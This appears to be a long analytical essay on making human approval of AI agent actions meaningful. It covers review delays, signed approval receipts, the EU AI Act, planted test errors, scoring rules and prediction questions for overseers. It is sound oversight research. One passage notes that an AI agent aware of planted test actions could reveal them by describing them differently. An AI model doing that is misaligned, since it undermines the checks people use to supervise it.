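Let m be the number of minutes a review takes, d the length of the delay, and w the share of waiting time that is lost to the overseer. If the overseer can only sit and watch the button, w is 1. If they can switch to other work, w is close to 0. At a dollar a minute, someone who skips the review loses wd. A reviewer spends m, plus w for every minute of delay left over once the review is done. The additional cost of reviewing is therefore

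m − w × min(m, d),

where min(m, d) is the smaller of the two times. The table uses the pass rates from the starting case in the previous section, 0.9 for reviewers and 0.5 for fakers, and leaves out the cost of filling in the form because it is the same for both.

| Review takes | Delay | Share of wait lost | Reviewer's cost | Faker's cost | Smallest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 min | none | – | $9 | $0 | $22.50 |
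| 9 min | 5 min | 0.2 | $9 | $1 | $20 |
| 9 min | 9 min | 0.2 | $9 | $1.80 | $18 |
| 9 min | 20 min | 0.2 | $11.20 | $4 | $18 |
| 9 min | 5 min | 1 | $9 | $5 | $10 |
| 9 min | 9 min | 1 | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| 1 min | 5 min | 0.2 | $1.80 | $1 | $2 |

Lengthening the delay from 9 minutes to 20 costs the reviewer and the faker $2.20 each and doesn't change the required reward. Once the delay is longer than the review, every additional minute adds the same cost to both. Experienced overseers reach that point soonest because they check fastest. Even a 30-second delay adds up to 100 minutes over a day with 200 prompts, and an overseer who can check most commands in five seconds spends nearly all of that time waiting.

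The required reward falls to zero, the bottom of the range, only if the overseer has nothing else to do during the nine-minute wait and so may as well read the change. A developer with several windows open can do other work, so for them w is probably small. The model also leaves out attention. A short pause might interrupt a habit of clicking even when it barely affects the incentive to review, or overseers might get used to the pause as they got used to the prompt. A principal could test this by giving the delay to a random half of the overseers and comparing how many bad actions each half catches.

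A typed confirmation requires the overseer to enter a word or name before the action goes ahead. It is good at preventing accidental approvals, and it can also alert the overseer to a mistake in the detail they type. Someone who has to type "production" before deleting a database may realize that they meant to delete the test copy. But the designer has to guess which detail is likely to be wrong. In the branch-deletion example, typing the server's name might alert a developer who meant to delete only local copies, while typing "delete" would not. Neither would help if the server was right but the pattern matched too many branches.

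If the prompt displays the word to type, the step takes the same time and effort whether or not the overseer reviews the action. Delays and typed confirmations also give overseers a reason to turn the gate off where they can. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI.

### A signed receipt, step by step

A company could also alter the time stamps in its own database, so they are only as trustworthy as the company. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a record that outsiders can check. The document is a work in progress submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and it comes from the company developing the protocol.

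In the draft's example, an AI agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million. The system writes the proposal as a structured record containing the amount, the currency, the recipient's account in scrambled form, the agent's identity and the company policy that applies. It then computes a hash of the record, a short string that would change if even one digit of the amount changed.

The system next prepares a document for each approver to sign. It contains hashes of the action and of the exact policy version, the names of the agent and the approver, the number of approvals required (two in this case), a random number used only once, and an expiry time 15 minutes away. The approver's software must display the transfer from the record that the hash covers, not from a separately supplied description, which could differ.

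The approver signs with a private key that, in the recommended setup, never leaves their phone, computer or security key. They unlock it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The company running the approval system doesn't hold the key, so it can't forge the signature. In the July version of the draft, Schrock also has approvers sign their refusals. In that version's example, the approver signs 3 minutes and 35 seconds after the system issues the request, so they looked at it for at most that long.

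In the strongest version of the design, the payment system itself checks the signatures before it releases the money, then marks the authorization as used so nobody can reuse it there. The finished receipt goes into a log that makes later tampering detectable.

An auditor with the receipt and trusted copies of the relevant public keys can check the receipt without contacting the company. They recompute the hashes, verify each signature, and confirm that the approvers differ from each other and from the agent. They also check that the log contains the receipt and that the recorded times fall within the permitted period. This shows that someone used the registered keys of two approvers to sign this exact transfer. Linking a key to a real person depends on the directory where the organization registered it. The receipt alone also can't show that the key is still valid today or that the transfer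 went through.

Schrock says that a receipt does not prove the approver understood the transfer. An optional part of the design records what the software was supposed to display, but it can't prove what appeared on the physical screen. According to Schrock, the protocol's gravest risk is that someone might sign one action while believing it to be another.

In the engagement condition, the receipt makes it much harder to fake someone else's approval, but overseers can still fake their own review just as easily. They touch the same sensor whether or not they read the details, and the software accepts the signature either way. In the Cigna case, the patient already had a letter with the doctor's signature. A receipt would have given him better proof of who signed and when, but not of whether the doctor had considered his case.

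Receipts can still support other evidence. They make time stamps harder to rewrite, and they establish who approved an action if a principal later wants to hold that person responsible. Schrock recommends reserving receipts for rare, high-risk actions, watching for signatures that arrive almost instantly, and tracking how often approvers refuse. Schrock notes that if approvers never refuse, either they receive only good actions or the approval step is ceremonial. Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of p, as it does for any approval rate.

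### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse its outputs.

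These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendment mainly moves deadlines and keeps the Act's risk-based approach. A developer's coding agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories in most uses.

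The requirements in this summary concern what overseers are able to do, not whether they reviewed a particular action. A company can easily demonstrate some of these abilities by showing that the override button works, that overseers have the authority to press it, and that they sometimes do. Signed receipts could document who made each decision.

It is harder to show that overseers can notice anomalies and resist relying on the system too much. The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which the company measures how many known errors overseers catch using the real interface at their normal workload. An auditor could also compare overseers' decisions when the system gives a wrong recommendation with their decisions when it gives none. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at every decision.

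Time stamps would be most useful to an auditor as evidence of non-compliance. If the workload leaves ten seconds for a decision that takes five minutes to check, oversight is not effective, however good the interface and training are. Even when overseers have ten minutes, the auditor still has to find out how they use the time.

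## Planted errors that only a real check would catch

If a principal can't tell how overseers use their time and pays them for correct decisions instead, an overseer who approves everything is paid whenever the AI system is right. The better the system gets, the less that overseer loses by not checking.

### Why paying for correct decisions becomes expensive

If a share p of actions are bad, an overseer who approves everything is correct 1 − p of the time. An overseer who catches a share q of the bad actions and never rejects a good one is correct 1 − p + pq of the time. In the engagement condition, the two pass rates therefore differ by only pq. Suppose a review takes $9 of the overseer's time and catches 80% of errors. If one action in ten is bad, the reward for a correct decision must be at least $112.50 to make reviewing worthwhile. If one in a thousand is bad, the reward must be at least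 $11,250, and the principal has to pay it for almost every action.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, it can lead a rational company to delay adopting better AI, to drop human oversight and accept occasional failures, or to choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less when an AI system is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know where to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem when the overseer is an AI model. The overseer gains less from auditing another model as that model behaves better.

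Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, the overseer chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, which costs c(e) and catches a share q(e) of the AI system's errors. In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If we measure everything in dollars, catching every error costs the overseer 50 cents per action and catching 80% costs 32 cents. An overseer who receives R for each correct decision can expect

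R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the overseer's expected pay at the rate Rp and their cost at the rate e, so their best choice is e = Rp. Effort of 0.8 therefore requires a reward of 0.8/p, which is $8 when p is 0.1 and $800 when p is 0.001. In the second case, the principal pays nearly $800 per action for effort that costs the overseer 32 cents.

Yin and colleagues' first theorem covers all linear payment schemes, in which each correct decision adds a fixed amount to the overseer's pay. If the overseer cares only about expected pay, keeping effort above any given level requires expected pay of at least a constant divided by p. This also applies when the principal checks a random sample of decisions and pays only for those, because nearly all the sampled actions are good too.

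Their second theorem covers any rule that pays more for more correct decisions, including bonuses for overall accuracy and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. To sustain effort at every accuracy level x, pay has to rise with x at a rate of at least C/(1 − x), where C is a constant. Adding up these increases gives a minimum expected payment of C·log(1/p). This grows much more slowly than 1/p, only tripling when p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, but it has no upper limit.

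The proof assumes a single payment rule that has to work at every p. A principal who knows p can do better by paying for long runs of correct decisions. When p is 0.001, a bonus of about $977 for 1,000 actions without a wrong decision also makes 0.8 the overseer's best level of effort. The overseer earns the bonus about 82% of the time, so it costs the principal only about 80 cents per action. But the principal then has to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were correct, by repeating the reviews or by waiting for missed errors to do damage. The model also rules out negative pay, so it leaves out fines and other stakes.

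An experiment with recruiters gives some support to the idea that people check an AI's work less when the AI is more accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' math ability from 44 job applications each, and he could compare their judgments with the applicants' real test scores. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to get recommendations from a perfect AI system, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was. Those with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system and followed its advice more often.

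Recruiters with the better system were also significantly less accurate, but only on a measure that weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates that 74.4% of their decisions were correct, compared with 75.4% for recruiters with the worse system and 72.3% for those without AI. He notes that the better system would have reached 85% by itself, so the recruiters reduced accuracy by overruling it. He also notes that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, which makes it hard to say what caused the difference. The finding on time spent seems more reliable than the one on accuracy, and it is the one that matters for the contracting paradox.

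Dell'Acqua concludes that companies may sometimes get better results from worse AI. Planted errors can give overseers the same reason to stay alert without requiring worse AI, as long as the planted actions never run.

### Money missing from the till

The economist David Rahman worked out the logic of planted errors in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), a paper about monitoring employees. In his example, Ann, a restaurant owner too busy to count the money in the till herself, hires Bob to count it each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give whichever report pays more without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

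In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his wage only if he counts the money.

How much Ann has to pay depends on how often she takes money. Suppose counting costs Bob $5 of effort and Ann takes money one night in 20. If Bob always reports that the till is correct without counting, he still gets paid on 19 nights out of 20. In the engagement condition, s_R is 1 and s_N is 0.95, so the wage must be at least $100 a night.

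Ann can reduce this cost by paying more for the rarer correct answer, as in Rahman's formal example. An owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, whose efforts each cost $1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, and asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ. When asked to monitor, Robinson earns 1/μ for correctly reporting that Friday worked, 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting that he shirked, and nothing for a wrong report. Friday earns 1/σ if the owner told him to work and Robinson confirms that he did.

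If μ is 0.95, Robinson earns about $1.05 for correctly reporting work and $20 for correctly reporting shirking. Monitoring earns him $2 on average but takes effort worth $1 to him. Guessing earns him $1 on average, whichever answer he gives, and takes no effort. He is indifferent between the two, so slightly higher payments would make monitoring the better choice. Under the same scheme, Ann would pay $5.26 for a correct report that nothing was missing and $100 for a correct report of a shortage. Her average cost would be about $10 a night instead of $100.

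Under Ann's deal, if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting the shortage. He would usually report it anyway, since he can't tell who took the money and Ann may well be the more likely person. At an approval gate, the principal can avoid this problem by examining every rejected action and paying the reviewer for catching real errors as well as planted ones. This is practical when rejections are rare.

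### A bonus that doesn't depend on the AI error rate

Yin and colleagues apply a similar idea to people who check an AI system's output. The principal turns a random share ρ of tasks into planted errors, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus b for each one the overseer corrects. In the simple version of their model, the overseer can expect

ρbe − e²/2,

and the best level of effort is e = ρb. If the principal plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays $16 for each one caught, effort is 0.8. The AI error rate does not appear in the formula. The average cost per task is 0.05 × 0.8 × $16, or 64 cents.

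| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct decision for effort of 0.8 | Expected pay per task | Expected planted-error bonus per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $8 | $7.84 | $0.64 |
| 0.01 | $80 | $79.84 | $0.64 |
| 0.001 | $800 | $799.84 | $0.64 |

The expected bonus doesn't depend on the planting rate either. With errors planted in only 1% of tasks, the bonus has to be $80, but the principal pays it a fifth as often. But overseers may not believe in a large bonus they hardly ever see, and people who dislike risk value a small chance of $80 less than a larger chance of $16. The 64 cents excludes base pay and the work of making the planted errors.

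The engagement condition gives the same result for an overseer who either reviews or doesn't. If a review costs $9 and catches 80% of errors, and 5% of actions are planted errors, the bonus must be at least $225. At that minimum, the principal pays the bonus on 4% of actions, for an average of $9 per action.

In Yin and colleagues' scheme, people who label data earn the bonus only if they supply the right label. An overseer at an approval gate can only approve or reject, so someone who rejected everything without looking would collect every bonus. The principal can prevent this by deducting money for rejecting good actions, paying for correct approvals as Rahman's owner does, or asking overseers what is wrong with the actions they reject.

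Overseers also have to know that some actions are planted errors, though not which ones, because neither a test nor a time stamp can motivate them if it's secret.

Yin and colleagues report that their method reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on an opinion survey and 70% on protein data. These savings come from simulations of reviewers' decisions, which assumed that detection equals effort and that effort costs e²/2. The method still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the expected effort. This suggests that the method can tolerate a weaker response to bonuses than the model predicts, but it doesn't test whether real reviewers respond in the way the model assumes.

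### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system reveals right away that the threat was fictional. Many countries require airports to use this system.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that airports also use the results to judge individual screeners. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. For screeners at these airports, B in the engagement condition is the value of avoiding this. Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats, and earlier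 studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

These rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's planted-command study, but screeners look for threats all day, know that fictional ones will appear and have passed a certification test. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the system. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that threat detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with those that did not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. The paper adds that the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

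Covert tests, in which investigators try to carry simulated weapons or explosives through a checkpoint, have produced much worse results. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers, and its parent department's inspector general runs its own tests. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office's testimony to Congress, refers to "persistent and troubling problems" across four such tests since 2014. The detailed results are classified, but International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an ABC News source who said screeners failed about 80% of the time in one of them. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another classified audit had raised serious concerns and that the TSA had not responded after five months.

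The 80% failure rate and the 88% catch rate come from different countries, and the source for the first is unnamed. Covert tests also examine the equipment and procedures, and the testers are experts at hiding things. Even so, a principal who saw only the results for projected images could easily become overconfident. A screener who catches most projected images is looking at the screen, which is what an attestation should establish, but may still miss a weapon that an expert has hidden.

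### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors may also help overseers who are already trying, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the detection rate, adjusted for false alarms, fell from 58% when half the displays contained a target to 40% when a tenth did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

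The effect is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them live which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Because the forced wait failed, there is one more reason to doubt that temporarily disabling an "approve" button will do much.

Planted targets worked better in Becker and colleagues' experiments, in which students looked for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each real target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and in one block the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target. In the fourth experiment, students detected 78.9% of the real targets of the type planted most often, compared with 70.5% without planting. Overall accuracy improved when the researchers told students afterward where the planted target had been, but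 planting helped even without this feedback. The researchers conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

However, the benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding an O, and vice versa. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter, which may explain the limit. At an approval gate, a principal who planted only destructive deletions might therefore train overseers to notice deletions but not a command that sends customer data to the wrong address. Letters on a screen are far simpler than shell commands, though, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples could help people notice a whole category of threat.

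A bonus may also help here, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets when they are rare. But planting errors is not always the best use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people examine each case.

### How many planted errors a principal needs

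Planted errors give an overseer a reason to review, and a principal may also want to use them to measure how reliable a particular overseer is, but this takes a long time. Suppose an overseer catches 20 planted errors out of 20. Someone with a true detection rate of 86% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05, so the principal can say with 95% confidence only that the overseer's detection rate is at least 86%. If 1% of actions are planted errors, an overseer must make about 2,000 approval decisions to see 20 of them, which takes 50 working days at 40 decisions a day.

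| Planted errors caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence | Decisions needed at a 1% planting rate | Decisions needed at a 5% planting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 78% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 5,900 | 1,180 |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 29,900 | 5,980 |

The overseer's care may also change during those months. Someone who reviewed carefully in January and stopped in March could still have a good average in April, so the principal has to choose between a precise estimate and a recent one. Fifty overseers would together make 2,000 decisions in a day, but the resulting estimate would describe the group rather than any one of them.

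A principal can use a few planted errors to find people who are barely reviewing, long before there is enough evidence to certify anyone as excellent. Someone who detects 80% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing three planted errors in a row, while someone who detects 13.6%, the group rate in Anthropic's study, has about a 65% chance.

An approval rate depends on both how often the AI system makes errors and how often overseers catch them. Planted errors help separate the two by measuring how often overseers catch errors. If overseers catch 80% of planted errors and correctly reject 2% of ordinary actions, then about 2.5% of ordinary actions are errors (2% / 0.8), and about 0.5% are errors that overseers approve. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

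### Recognizable planted errors

Overseers who can recognize a planted error without doing the review can collect the bonus and ignore everything else. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 X-ray images with threats projected onto them. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The rate was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

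An image can look odd without being recognizable at a glance as a planted one, so the share that screeners would recognize during their work is probably lower than 34%. But suppose an overseer at an approval gate could instantly recognize 34% of planted errors. In the earlier example with a 5% planting rate, only about 3.4% of the remaining actions would be planted errors. With a $16 bonus, the best level of effort on those actions would fall from 0.8 to about 0.54. The principal would also get a misleading result, because the overseer would catch about 69% of planted errors (all of the obvious ones and 54% of the others) but only 54% of real errors.

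Yin and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The overseer is motivated by the chance they assign to an ordinary-looking action being a planted error, and makes no effort if they think that chance is zero. They suggest two ways to make planted errors convincing. The principal can insert a plausible mistake into a correct AI output, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave a recognizable pattern. Or the principal can reuse real mistakes that the AI system made and people corrected. These look natural, but a reliable system produces few of them.

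Old mistakes can also be hard to reuse at an approval gate. A command from last spring may name a branch that no longer exists, and an overseer who looks up the branch will know something is odd. The principal would need to adapt the command to the current project.

Overseers might also copy the answers of a second AI model instead of checking each action themselves. The automated check in Anthropic's study caught most of the planted commands, so copying could be an easy way to earn the bonus. This would provide some real protection, but the principal could get it more cheaply by running the model directly. To find out whether a person adds anything, the principal should include planted errors that the available models miss.

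### Leaks between reviewers

Overseers who work together can warn each other. On April 28, 2006, a TSA official sent an email with the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test," according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) concluded that TSA officials had compromised its covert testing methods and had made no effort to inform the office. The warning came from management, which had its own reasons to want the airports to do well. An employer that has to report its overseers' catch rate to a regulator would also have reasons to want them to do well.

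Rahman's contract has a similar weakness, because Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do, and then neither would need to make an effort. Rahman points out that keeping this information to themselves is also an equilibrium. But colleagues who sit in the same office and dislike being tested will probably talk. Giving each overseer a different planted error makes a warning less useful, since knowing what a colleague saw doesn't reveal what will come next. An AI agent that knows which of its actions are planted could also give them away by describing them differently, so the software that inserts them should be separate from the agent.

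### False alarms

Overseers who expect planted errors may reject more good actions. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms as targets become rarer, so making errors seem more common could increase both detections and false alarms. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the false-alarm rate was 0.4% when a tenth of displays contained a target and 2% when half did. Becker and colleagues found no significant increase in false alarms, but their task involved telling a T from an L, which is easy once someone is looking at the letter, whereas it is often harder to tell whether a shell command is dangerous.

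An increase of that size would stop 16 more good actions in every 1,000. If p is 0.001, those 1,000 actions contain one real error on average, so raising the detection rate from 14% to 80% would catch about 0.66 more errors. The principal would therefore accept about 24 unnecessary rejections for each additional error caught. That is worthwhile if the error would erase a customer database and the rejections each lose a few minutes, but not if the error would only misname a file.

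Planted errors also take time to review and can cause alarm. An overseer who finds a command to delete the production database may reasonably phone the security team. Telling overseers about a planted error as soon as they have made their decision avoids most of this, and also gives them the feedback that improved accuracy in Becker and colleagues' experiment. But overseers then see many known examples and may get better at recognizing which errors are planted.

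### Making sure that a planted action never runs

The test must not cause the damage that the gate exists to prevent. Anthropic changed only the displayed text, which is simple but requires a gate that can display one action and run another. Schrock's signed receipts are meant to prevent that mismatch. A company that used both methods would have to make an exception for tests, which an attacker might exploit.

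Alternatively, the planted action can be a real proposal that the system blocks after approval. The component that runs approved actions would check each one against a secret list of planted errors. If that check fails, an approved planted error will run. A safer design gives planted actions no access to the real system, so even a mistake in the list can't do harm. The branch-deletion command, for example, could point to an up-to-date copy of the project. An overseer who looked up the matching branches would see the same ones as on the real server, and if the command ran, it would delete only copies.

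A planted error can also cause harm through what people do after approving it. An overseer who approves a planted command to delete old branches may tell colleagues that the branches are gone, or may notice that nothing happened and run the command by hand. The system therefore has to tell the overseer immediately that the command was planted and did not run, and mark the record so that nobody later mistakes the approval for permission.

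Someone outside the group being tested should also know about the test. According to the TSA's page *Covert Testing*, the agency, for safety, tells local police on the morning testing begins, but tells local TSA managers only after it has started. At an approval gate, the security team could have the same role as the police, with access to the list of planted errors and the authority to stop the test.

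## Required predictions about what the action will do

Planted errors test overseers only on actions that the principal made up. To test them on real actions, the principal can ask for a prediction before each approval. The overseer reads the proposed action and states what it will change, and can't revise the answer later. The action then runs, and the system compares the result with the prediction. For example, before approving the branch-deletion command, a developer might have to say which branches will be left on the shared server.

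Overseers can't always be certain what an action will do, so a principal may prefer to ask them for a probability, such as the chance that the action will fail. Scoring these probabilities fairly takes some care.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose an overseer believes that an action has a 20% chance of failing. The simplest penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If the overseer honestly reports 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If they report 0, the expected penalty is 0.2, so they do better by claiming that the action can't fail.

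A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) define as the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better. The overseer in the example now expects a loss of 0.16 from reporting 0.2, compared with 0.2 from reporting 0 and 0.25 from reporting 0.5. In general, if the chance of failure is p and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

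p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The last term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting honestly. An honest forecaster who knows only the usual failure rate still loses p(1 − p) on average.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that squared-error scoring keeps reports honest only if forecasters are neutral about risk and value the reward equally whatever the outcome. At an approval gate, the forecast also affects the decision, so an overseer who will miss a deadline if the principal blocks an action has a reason to understate the chance that the action will fail.

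### Paying for the effort of finding out

An overseer can honestly report the usual failure rate every time without reading anything, so the principal needs a score that also rewards finding out more about the action.

In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), Osband studied a planner who hires a forecaster of unknown expertise. The forecaster can buy additional precision at a constant price, and the planner can't verify the precision or the price. Osband derived contracts that balance the planner's losses from poor forecasts against the payments to the forecaster. Making forecasters compete was worth much more than letting each choose a contract suited to their expertise.

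Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg analyzed a simpler case in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020). An expert has to predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can practice with the coin today, at a cost of c per flip. Every proper rule makes the expert report honestly, but some rules make them flip the coin more often for the same average pay. The researchers found the rule that minimizes the expert's error.

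Even under the best rule, the expert's error falls slowly as the reward grows. After n flips, the typical error is around 1/√n, so the squared-error loss is around 1/n. One more flip reduces that loss by about 1/n², and the expert stops when the reduction is no longer worth c. The number of flips is then roughly 1/√c and the error is roughly the fourth root of c. To halve the error, the principal has to multiply the reward by about 16.

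### Why "will it fail?" is a poor question

If 1% of actions fail, an overseer who always forecasts a 1% chance of failure has an expected Brier loss of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. An overseer who predicts every outcome perfectly has a loss of zero, which is an improvement of less than 0.01. If half of all actions failed, perfect prediction would improve the score by 0.25 over always forecasting 50%.

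A different scoring formula can't do much about this. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, 2020) derives the largest incentive to gather information that any proper scoring rule can give when payments are capped. The table applies this result to a review that costs the overseer $9 and reveals for certain whether the action will fail.

| Chance of failure | Gain from perfect foresight, Brier score | Largest payment needed | Gain under the best rule | Largest payment needed |
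|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | $36 | 0.5 | $18 |
| 10% | 0.09 | $100 | 0.1 | $90 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | $909 | 0.01 | $900 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | $9,009 | 0.001 | $9,000 |

The best rule amounts to a bet with the same uneven payments as Rahman's contract for Robinson. At a 1% failure rate, the overseer earns $900 for correctly predicting a failure, about $9 for correctly predicting a success, and nothing for a wrong answer. A perfect reviewer therefore earns $18 on average.

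That is affordable, but the principal would presumably stop an action the overseer expects to fail, so nobody would find out whether the overseer had earned the $900.

It is easier to change the question. The principal should ask the overseer to predict something that is hard to guess without reading the action but easy to work out after reading it, such as which records it will change or which automated test it will break. Even an action that is almost certain to succeed can have many possible effects, and an overseer who hasn't read it won't know which to expect.

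### One question about a database migration

A database migration is a script that changes how a database is organized or moves data within it. Suppose an AI agent working for an online shop proposes one called "Archive inactive customers". The script archives customers who have not ordered anything for two years, unless they have store credit or an active subscription. Before approving it, the overseer has to predict which of four customers it will archive.

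| Customer | Last order | Last login | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years ago | 3 years ago | $40 store credit |
| B | 18 months ago | 18 months ago | No credit or subscription |
| C | 26 months ago | Last week | No credit or subscription |
| D | 3 years ago | Last month | Active subscription |

The answer is C, because the script checks orders, not logins. Someone who has read the script can work this out in a minute, while someone who has read only the title would probably choose A or B. The answer may also make a careful overseer pause, since a customer who logged in last week doesn't seem inactive.

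The system can generate the answer choices and the answer key by running the migration on a copy of the database, then picking one customer who moved and three who stayed. The three should have nearly met the criteria for being moved, because an overseer who hasn't opened the script could still rule out a customer who ordered something yesterday. The correct answer also shouldn't always be the most surprising one, or overseers will learn to choose that.

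Suppose reading the script takes nine minutes and answering takes one, at a dollar a minute. An overseer who has read it answers correctly 95% of the time, and one who guesses immediately is right 25% of the time. The engagement condition is then

(0.95 − 0.25)B ≥ $9 + $1 − $0,

so B must be at least $14.29. Overseers may find better shortcuts than guessing, though.

| What the overseer does instead of reviewing | Cost | Pass rate | Smallest B |
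|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | $0 | 0.25 | $14.29 |
| Rules out two options, then guesses | $0 | 0.50 | $22.22 |
| Asks an AI assistant | $0 | 0.90 | $200 |
| Reads only the lines that select customers | $3 | 0.95 | No reward is enough |

The last shortcut works because the overseer knows the question before reading. To prevent it, the system can draw a question at random after the overseer has closed the script. If the script has four equally long parts, someone who read only one would pass about 42.5% of the time. With B at $15, the overseer would net $4.25 by reading everything, $3.75 by guessing, and about $3.13 by reading one part.

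Asking more questions mainly protects honest overseers. If approval requires two correct answers out of three, a reader passes 99.3% of the time instead of 95%, and a guesser passes 15.6% of the time. At a minute per question, the smallest B is $14.35, almost the same as before. Requiring two out of three is a simple threshold rule, and *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) compares rules of this general kind with rules that add up separate scores within fixed limits.

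Li and colleagues show that averaging scores across many questions can waste most of the incentive. They suggest scoring forecasters only on the question where they expect to do best, which tends to be the one where they have learned something surprising. They apply this to students grading each other's work. A student who hasn't read an assignment can only predict the class average for each criterion, so a good rule rewards spotting mistakes that few assignments contain. At an approval gate, the overseer could similarly choose the effect of the migration that someone would least expect from its title.

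The principal can also save money by scoring only some of the answers, but the incentive falls in proportion. If the system scores one answer in ten, B has to be about $143 instead of $14.29.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

Overseers who see an AI system's recommendation first may base their own judgment on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

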